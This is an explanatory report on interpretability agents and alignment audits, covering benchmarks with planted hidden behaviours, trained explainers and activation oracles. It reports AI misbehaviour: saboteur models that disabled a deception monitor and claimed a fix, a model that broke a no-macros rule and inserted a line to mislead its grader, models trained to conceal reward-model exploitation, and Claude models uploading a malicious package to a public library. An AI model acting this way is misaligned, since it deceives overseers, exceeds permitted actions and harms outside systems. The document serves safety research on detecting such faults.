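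The researchers also tried HyVE on a natural circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. A team that included Ziyu Yao, one of HyVE's creators, had published the circuit after the reported training cutoffs of the agents' models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often credited components whose output resembled the answer, even when disabling them made little difference. Ten components are too few to rank the three models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

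### Refining labels and finding features

An agent explaining part of a circuit knows what task the components perform together, but an agent explaining an autoencoder feature usually has no such context. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that works on features in Google's small Gemma 2 models. One loop improves explanations, and another finds features worth explaining.

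The explaining loop starts with a one-shot label for a feature, based on the texts that activate it most. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, up to four times.

The original label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. The agent noticed that the texts were in informal French, which the label didn't mention. For another feature, the agent's revisions grew more elaborate, adding hyphenated scientific terms and traces of Spanish grammar, but they ranked below both the original label and the simple alternative "coding snippets and equations". The system flagged this feature as probably having several meanings.

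Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that refined labels consistently beat one-shot labels. The refined label was better for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

These percentages are weak evidence that revision improves labels, because each original label competed against four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to this, and GPT-4o mini's original labels won nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The chance rate for revisions may be somewhat lower than 80%, since they often resemble each other. If all four were identical, it would be 50%. The win rates therefore don't show whether revision helped. The agent also revised its labels to do better on the same seven measures that decided the winner. A direct comparison between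 the original and final labels, on fresh texts and with a different measure, would be more informative.

Users often know what topic they care about but not which of many thousands of features to inspect. The finding loop compares groups of texts, such as texts in different languages, and looks for features that fire much more strongly on one group than on the rest. An AI judge then screens the candidates. For Arabic and Hebrew, this reduced 3,394 candidates to six. Across the languages and other topics tested, the remaining features fired more on the relevant texts than on random ones.

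The best evidence for this loop comes from a different kind of model, trained with most of its weights forced to zero. Researchers had taken about a day to identify by hand four neurons involved in closing quotation marks in code. The system found two of them in under two minutes. It was unlikely to find one of the others, which responds to both single and double quotation marks and so doesn't distinguish between the groups of text. The result came more from a fixed statistical procedure than from an agent's judgement, but it did not depend on memory of the published answer.

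Refining labels with GPT-4o mini cost about 0.6 cents per feature, 34 times as much as a one-shot label, and the projected cost with GPT-5.4 is about 12 cents. Refining labels for all 16 million features in the GPT-4 autoencoder would cost roughly $100,000 with GPT-4o mini or $2 million with GPT-5.4. Either sum is small for a frontier developer, so for this job the quality of the labels matters more than the price.

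### One feature among 131,072

In September 2026, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents on finding features. The agents searched dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection released for the Gemma 2 models. A dictionary here is the full set of features from one autoencoder. Each dictionary in the test had 131,072 features and covered one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT.

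An agent receives a concept, such as "Portuguese", "cat" or "tax filing". It writes texts, sees which features they activate, compares the candidates and submits one. There are 20 such tasks, and each of the ten agents attempted every task three times. The researchers compared the chosen feature with a reference that experts had selected, using three scores:

- **Rank** measures how prominently the feature fires on texts about the concept, compared with the other features in the dictionary. A score of 100 means it does as well as the experts' choice.
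- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates those texts from similar ones that don't express the concept.
- **Steering** measures how much of the concept appears in the model's writing when the researchers artificially strengthen the feature.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
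| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features were only about half as effective as the experts' at changing what the model writes. A feature that responds to a kind of text may not cause the model to produce it. The set-up partly explains the agents' weaker result, because they could observe activations during their search but could not try steering.

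Claude Opus 5 did both good and bad research. In one search for a "cat" feature, it found a candidate that fired strongly on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and the feature fired on those too. Opus 5 correctly concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and chose a better one. In a search for a Portuguese feature, it wrote a sensible set of matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its candidate scored 3.81 on the Portuguese passage and 4.50 on the English one, but Opus 5 submitted the feature anyway.

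Such misreadings were common enough for Tan and colleagues to treat them as a main weakness of the agents. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that scored 70.25 on a patient history containing no symptoms, and dismissed the result as negligible in its report. In 27 of its 60 searches, Opus 5 tested the experts' feature but chose another. In 21 of its searches, Sonnet 5 came across the experts' feature but didn't test it directly.

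#### How good is the experts' choice?

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the researchers used the evaluation texts when selecting and checking the experts' features, while the agents never saw those texts. Some of the experts' choices are also debatable. For property listings, two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94 on steering, while the experts' feature scored 39. However, the agents' features made a third to a half of the model's replies broken or repetitive, which the steering score does not penalise.

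The average can also hide a good answer. In one search, GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature, 89 against 85. But it fired more weakly on Portuguese texts, ranking about 643rd in the dictionary on average, compared with 13th for the experts' feature. That gave it a rank score of 4 and pulled its average down to 64. Someone who wanted to make a model write Portuguese might still prefer Sol's feature.

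Even so, these cases don't explain the whole gap in steering. The comparison between agents may be more useful, since all of them were measured against the same reference. Among the models with a score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, rankings on the benchmark and the index were closely correlated (0.8). This supports the developers' expectation that better general models will make better interpretability agents, though the sample was small, with at most ten agents, and none had special training for the work.

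### Does it help to let an agent choose its experiments?

Haklay and colleagues found no overall gain from autonomy, while Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reported a consistent one. The difference is partly due to a weak comparison in the second study, which tested four revisions against one original. The studies also gave their one-shot systems very different evidence. Haklay and colleagues provided the results of patching and two other kinds of experiment, which left the agent less to discover. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando provided only the texts that most activated a feature, so their agent had both additional evidence and the freedom to choose it.

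The older FIND benchmark showed the same effect. Its agent did much worse than a one-shot method at identifying a function's subject, but the two tied when both received the same list of words.

Khan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they removed parts of the same agent. Removing the stage that tests hypotheses lowered the share of tasks the agent identified from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share fell by only three percentage points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. GPT-5.4's tests often failed to run and Qwen's were poorly designed, so removing them made little difference. Testing seems to help agents that can both design good experiments and run them.

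But removing a stage also removes the evidence it produces, so this doesn't isolate the value of letting the agent choose experiments. A better trial, which none of the four studies ran, would give two systems the same number of experiments on components with known answers. A program would choose the experiments for one system, and the agent would choose them for the other.

Writing more texts doesn't appear to be enough for an agent to do well. Kimi K3 came first on SAEScientist-Bench with an average of 39 texts per search, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 and came seventh. Giving an agent more freedom can also reduce how much it tests. HyVE had to attempt a test of every hypothesis, whereas Claude Code could skip the test and often did.

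The choice of experiment should matter most when routine evidence fits several explanations. For example, a standard set of texts about cats would not reveal that a feature detects the letters "cat" rather than the animal. That requires testing a word like "copycat". MAIA's experiments on images were useful for the same reason. An agent adds less when a fixed set of interventions already distinguishes the likely explanations. Developers could therefore label most components in one shot and use agents only where the label predicts the component's behavior poorly or the answer is important.

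### Small models and ageing agents

All four studies used subject models that are tiny by current standards. The largest, Gemma-2-9B-IT, has about 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million, and the artificial circuits are smaller still. Frontier developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Transluce's largest oversight assistant has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 120 times as many as Gemma-2-9B-IT.

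The tasks were also small. Most of the circuits produce a single word or number, and the researchers who first described them had already worked out which components to study. Explaining why a frontier model misled a user might involve thousands of tokens of reasoning and an unknown set of components. Good performance on the acronym circuit is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle that task.

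These results may understate what current agents can do, because they come from older models. Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used models from 2024 and 2025, and Khan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and other models from the same period. Only SAEScientist-Bench included models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have since released stronger ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. The stronger models would probably make fewer coding errors and might misread fewer measurements.

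Future agents could also do better on all these tests partly because the answers were in their training data. Each new generation of models can learn from the latest interpretability papers, and Khan and colleagues have published their benchmark with its annotations. To tell whether agents have become better investigators, researchers will need to test them on new circuits and keep the answers private.

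## Whether agents find hidden problems in whole models

A developer about to release a model wants to know whether it has a serious fault that nobody has noticed. Developers call the search for such faults an alignment audit. The investigator doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and the question is much broader than in explaining a circuit, where an agent starts with a narrow question about parts that someone else has picked out.

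Agents now find many of the faults that researchers plant in models. They also help with real audits, although people still do much of the explaining. Claude models have carried out several attacks on real computer systems. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the faults behind these attacks, but it did not learn from its audits how severe the faults were.

### How an auditing test works

1. Researchers train a model to have a particular fault and to hide it.
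2. They give an investigator the model and some tools, but not the answer.
3. The investigator reports what it thinks is wrong.
4. A judge compares the report with the planted fault.

Researchers can then measure how often an investigator succeeds. They can't do this in a real audit, where nobody knows what the investigator missed.

One widely used test involves a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and a more harmful one was giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.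 Noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough to pass the test, because the investigator must discover that the model is exploiting what it learned about errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden problem. A team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, so agents are useful for comparing auditing tools even if they are worse auditors than people.

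### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic presented agents for three parts of an audit:

| Agent | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden cause of a model's behaviour | Solved the Haiku test in 13% of runs | Fixated on early hypotheses |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers specify | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs | Struggled with subtle or rare behaviours |
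| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | Left many transcripts for people to review |

The investigator is the closest of these to an interpretability agent. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used those tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it.

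To counter the fixation on early ideas, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time, so the gain is smaller than one might expect. The runs may have tended to miss the same clues, or combining the findings may have lost some correct ones.

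The human teams did better, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison. The agents' score may also overstate their ability, because Anthropic used the same Haiku model to develop the investigator and to test it. The agents sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### One investigation, step by step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the test in 2026 with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. They gave some of the agents a natural language autoencoder, a trained explainer that turns an activation into a short text. A typical successful run with only this tool and conversation goes as follows:

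1. The agent asks the model for something ordinary, such as a recipe, and notices out-of-place chocolate.
2. It applies the explainer to the activations across the model's response.
3. Some of the resulting texts describe the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases". These mentions are most common at the marker that opens the model's reply.
4. The agent concludes that the odd behaviour has a wider cause and submits a report.
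5. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the report against a fixed set of criteria.

The third step reveals what the model has learned to conceal in conversation. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connects them.

Most runs still failed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs with the explainer and under 3% without it. The researchers trained the explainer on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explainers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several explainers.

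Access to training data helped the agents. Those that could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages of training did worse, because they wrongly assumed the fault had started there and spent most of their time on that data.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

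A tool that works on one model may not work on others. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant named PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, appear only in the right setting, in this case policy discussions.

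The team made four versions for each behaviour, training two on example conversations and two on 40,000 documents describing PRISM-4 behaving that way. They then trained one of each pair to keep the behaviour secret by showing it good replies, and the other by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before this secrecy training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

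The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the subject model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge matched any of them to the planted behaviour. The team ran each set-up 16 times on every model, making 11,648 audits in total.

Ten guesses are generous. An agent that put flattery on every list would be right about four of the 56 models without learning anything about them. This inflates the success rates, though it matters less when comparing tools:

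| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Another AI writes many passages for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The model writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The model must continue replies whose opening words another AI has chosen | 51.6% |
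| Manual versions of these three | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads conversations that a separate red-teaming agent held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. A model that has learned to withhold information in that role may still output it when writing other kinds of text.

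One of the hidden behaviours is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Agents that only chatted with the model rarely discovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With automated user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different labs and found the favouritism. Among the models with weaker secrecy training, this method worked in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

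Text completion leads overall because of its results on the document-trained models. On those models, it succeeded in 87% of runs with weaker secrecy training and 83% with stronger, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Asking a model to continue a document is a good way to find a fault that came from documents, but a fault that arises by accident may have no documents describing it.

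The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, with an average success rate of 22%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

### Why useful tools didn't always help

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

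The agent often didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where it had the manual version of text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The automated versions did better largely because they tried many varied inputs without relying on the agent to do so.

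Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Sometimes the agents had the right evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became far more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents called it sycophancy.

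Most of these are failures of the investigator, and Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models. Newer agents would probably do better, as stronger general models did at finding features in SAEScientist-Bench. But the models they investigate would also be more capable, and perhaps better at keeping secrets.

### How much does access to internals add?

The case for interpretability agents is much weaker if an agent can find the same faults by talking to a model. The AuditBench results support this concern. On document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, the success rate rose from 40% with chat alone to an average of 47% across the five white-box tools. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger secrecy training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points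 on conversation-trained models.

Honesty steering lowers these averages, and the better white-box tools did help the agent find behaviours it missed with chat alone. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when specific legislation came up. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, an explainer trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with automated text completion and 15 with prefilling, so it didn't need white-box access to find this behaviour.

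The Haiku test is the best evidence on the other side. In 2025 Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to solving it. In the same work, the agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the Haiku model, including the invented study, but failed with one trained on data without it. This makes the interpretability tools' contribution less impressive because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the autoencoder may have been an elaborate way to search the training data.

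Their own result is harder to dismiss, because the explainer's training data didn't include the study. The explainer started as a copy of the Haiku model, so it already had some knowledge of the study in its weights, but a developer could make such a copy in a real audit too. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify sandbagging models.

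The two main tests gave different results partly because only the Haiku test included a natural language autoencoder. They also had different goals, since AuditBench tests whether agents can find out what a model does, which they can often see by putting it in the right situation, while the Haiku test is about why the model does it. In the Haiku test, the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but it helped them connect those behaviours to a cause. White-box tools therefore seem most useful after someone has noticed odd behaviour.

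### What agents and people do in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used its agents to help audit Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The red-teaming agent helped reveal what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, the model's tendency to drift into spiritual language in long conversations. Before later releases, Anthropic used a similar agent to hold and score thousands of test conversations.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless models for comparison. For example, one saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made it stop checking for deception and then reported that it had fixed the problem. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide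 which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summary of all of them left that evidence out. If 20 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour and the other 2,080 average 3, the overall average is 3.06, much like a harmless model's. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

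The harmless models also misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, which made the comparison harder. The agent would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But none of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the test was easy in the most important respect.

#### Explaining strange behaviour before release

In the 2026 audits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, white-box tools mostly helped researchers explain behaviour they had already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The researchers suspected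 that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

Automated auditing also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator-like tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explainer's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this explanation.

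During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the same kind of explainer was useful in a case of cheating. The model had used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The explainer's output described the line as a way to mislead the grader. The model's written reasoning contained no mention of this purpose.

In these cases, agents contributed to safety work by helping to find suspicious behaviour, but researchers decided what the internal evidence meant and how to check it. The cases are therefore not examples of an agent doing a white-box investigation by itself.

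#### The cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

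Claude did much of the searching and sorting in the investigation. Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. An earlier agent-led search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. Staff found them while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Researchers then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Much of their evidence came from black-box experiments. They showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its steps. The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, to make it more obvious that the internet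 was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions about 45% of the time.

The white-box evidence supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19%) the natural language autoencoder indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own. It trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

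AI graders classified most of the outputs. People designed the graders and read the cases the graders flagged, but couldn't check every output because there were too many. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, even with access to the model's internals and training data.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed a problem this severe in Mythos 5. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, it built a simulated version and had its automated auditor run the simulation 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

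These percentages may be too high, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, they suggest that the fault was easy to elicit once people had thought of the right situation, and that the main difficulty was thinking of that situation rather than recognising the behaviour. Agents that choose their own experiments face the same problem, since they can also fail to imagine the circumstances that matter.

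There are also technical reasons to expect planted faults to be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerges over a long training process may be more diffuse. The method of planting can also matter a lot, as shown by the large differences in AuditBench between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which method best imitates an accidental fault.

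Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, which also makes the agent's job easier because it knows there is something to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure false alarms on clean models. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and Bowman put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50%. In a real audit, even that much suspicion would take more work to resolve.

Natural faults can be easier to find in some respects. Anthropic found no attempt by the models in the cybersecurity incidents to hide evidence of what they had done, whereas the AuditBench models had been trained to be secretive. An unexpected reply in Russian is also hard to miss. But nobody knows how many natural faults go unfound, so there is no success rate for them comparable to AuditBench's 58%. One way to get closer to such a rate would be to keep copies of models whose faults turned out worse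 than their audits had suggested, such as Mythos 5, and test new agents on them without telling the agents what went wrong.

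## Whether models trained to read activations work on the largest systems

Transluce and several other groups are building trained explainers, which turn a subject model's activations directly into descriptions or answers. They hope this approach can keep working as models grow, even if general-purpose agents can't. The explainers should improve with more training data, much of which researchers can generate automatically by running the subject model.

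Trained explainers already run on some of the largest models, but it is less clear that their answers come from the activations. A language model can write a plausible description of another model without reading its activations.

### The 2024 neuron explainer

Transluce's first trained explainer dates from October 2024 and describes single neurons. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B, and its training builds on the explain-simulate-score method that OpenAI introduced in 2023:

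1. Collect texts on which a neuron fires strongly.
2. Have a language model write several candidate descriptions of the neuron.
3. Score each description by how well a simulator can predict the neuron's activations from it, and keep the best.
4. Fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model to write that description when it sees the same texts.

Suppose the candidate explanations for one neuron are "names of rivers", "geography" and "water", with scores of 0.71, 0.48 and 0.35. Only "names of rivers", which scored highest, becomes a training example. With examples from many neurons, the explainer learns to write in one attempt an explanation that used to take several attempts and a round of scoring.

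Transluce used the finished explainer to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B. The explainer wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, a far more capable general model. This is good evidence that a model trained for a narrow task can outperform a more capable general model on it, although GPT-4 is a weak baseline by 2026 standards.

The simulator is the weak point of the training loop, because the explainer learns to write descriptions that help this particular simulator predict well, and those may not be the most accurate ones. For example, a neuron might fire on the second item of every list. If the simulator is bad at counting, the correct description might score 0.40 and the incorrect description "nouns in a list" might score 0.55, so training would teach the explainer to prefer the incorrect one.

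The explainer can't change the real activations, which limits how far this can go, because a description has to contain some information about the neuron to score well. Steinhardt prefers to measure an oversight assistant by what its users learn about the subject model. This would also help, because a description useful only to a simulator would do badly, but the 2024 training loop didn't include such a test. A commenter on Steinhardt's *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* asked more generally how robust oversight methods are to optimisation.

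A more direct remedy is to score each description in several ways. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used agents to generate neuron descriptions and put them through four tests. One test uses simulation, and another involves writing new inputs for the neuron. At least one company now prefers agents for a task on which a small specialist model once beat GPT-4.

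### Activation oracles

A person overseeing a model usually has a particular question, which a list of neuron descriptions may not answer. *LatentQA* proposed training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems very different from their training. An oracle typically starts as a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra weights to train. It is used as follows:

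1. Run the subject model on a text and save its activations at one layer, which gives one list of numbers per token.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and an empty placeholder for each saved activation.
3. While the oracle processes the placeholders, add the saved activations to the oracle's own.
4. Let the oracle write its answer in ordinary language.

The oracle never receives the original text. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, adjusting the extra weights to make the right answer more likely. According to Federico Torrielli's summary of *Activation Oracles*, the training set has about a million examples, with activations taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model. Some examples ask about the instructions in a system prompt, and others are classification questions. A third type gives the oracle the activations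 on a few consecutive tokens and asks for the words just before or after them. Researchers can make as many examples of this last type as they want, because any text can supply them.

The best-known test uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that play a game like Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle can recover the word from the activations, even though its training did not include models with secrets. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that more training data and more varied data both improved the oracles, as supporters of specialised training had hoped. Oracles have also helped agents in audits, including the audit of the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

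#### Answers that the activations don't support

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to be proven wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confabulated, stating invented details with confidence. This is especially damaging in an interpretability tool because the user often has no independent way to tell an invented detail from a real one.

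Even correct answers could be misleading. Most of an oracle's training involves predicting words near an activation, so it can often reconstruct roughly what the text said and then paraphrase it. The researchers call this text inversion. If a model accepts a bribe in a role-play and the oracle reports that the model is "considering something unethical", the oracle may only have decoded the word "bribe", which anyone could read in the transcript. An oracle is also a capable language model and can sometimes answer from general knowledge. If asked why a model recommended a certain antibiotic, it could give a sensible medical reason without using the activations.

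Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026). They trained the oracles on text the subject model had written, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the formula for inserting them. The oracles became much nicer to work with, but the team called the gain in capability marginal. The team also released AObench, a set of tests that should make it easier to tell whether later oracles are better.

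Training can also teach an oracle to overlook something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The oracles shared the same training questions and procedure, but some trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from a version that plays Taboo. One plausible explanation is that a Taboo model keeps its secret word active whatever it is reading. The word then never helps the oracle answer a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If that is right, an oracle trained on a model with a constant hidden goal might learn to ignore the goal too.

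### Predictive Concept Decoders

In December 2025 Transluce introduced Predictive Concept Decoders, which force the information in the activations through a short list of concepts:

1. An encoder reads the subject model's activations on a passage and measures how strongly each concept in a large dictionary is present.
2. It keeps only the few strongest concepts.
3. A decoder, which is a language model, receives that list along with a question about the subject model.
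4. The decoder writes an answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder uses the encoder's list of concepts to predict what comes next in ordinary text, and the team uses the prediction errors to improve both the encoder and the decoder. In the second, the team fine-tunes the decoder to answer questions. Because the encoder makes its list without access to the question, it has to find concepts that are useful for many different questions.

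Researchers label the concepts afterwards, from the texts that activate them, instead of choosing them in advance. They label autoencoder features the same way. Vincent Huang and four colleagues, who developed the method, found that the concepts became easier to label as the training data grew. Their decoders could detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and reveal when a model had secretly used a hint.

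An investigator can check the decoder's answer against the list. If the list contains "Russian language" and "alcohol", and the decoder answers that the user lives in Moscow, the investigator can see that the decoder added Moscow itself. An activation oracle provides no such list. However, the check depends on accurate labels, and a short list may leave out the concept that mattered. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) groups these decoders with other methods that can confabulate.

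### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles and concept decoders learn from questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of correct descriptions of what a model was "thinking". Anthropic's natural language autoencoder scores descriptions without such a list, on the assumption that a good description of an activation should contain enough information for another model to reconstruct the activation.

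The autoencoder has two parts. Both start as copies of the subject model:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description in English.
2. The reconstructor reads the description inside a fixed prompt. It includes only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation.
3. The program takes the reconstructor's activation on the last token of that prompt and applies a learned linear adjustment. It needs the adjustment because the reconstructor is reading *about* the original text instead of reading the text itself.
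4. The program compares the result with the original activation.

In the public version of the method, the program first scales the original activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. The verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative of the squared distance between the scaled activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, so a perfect reconstruction gets 0. For example, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) and a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6) differ by 0.2 in each place. The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the reward is −0.08.

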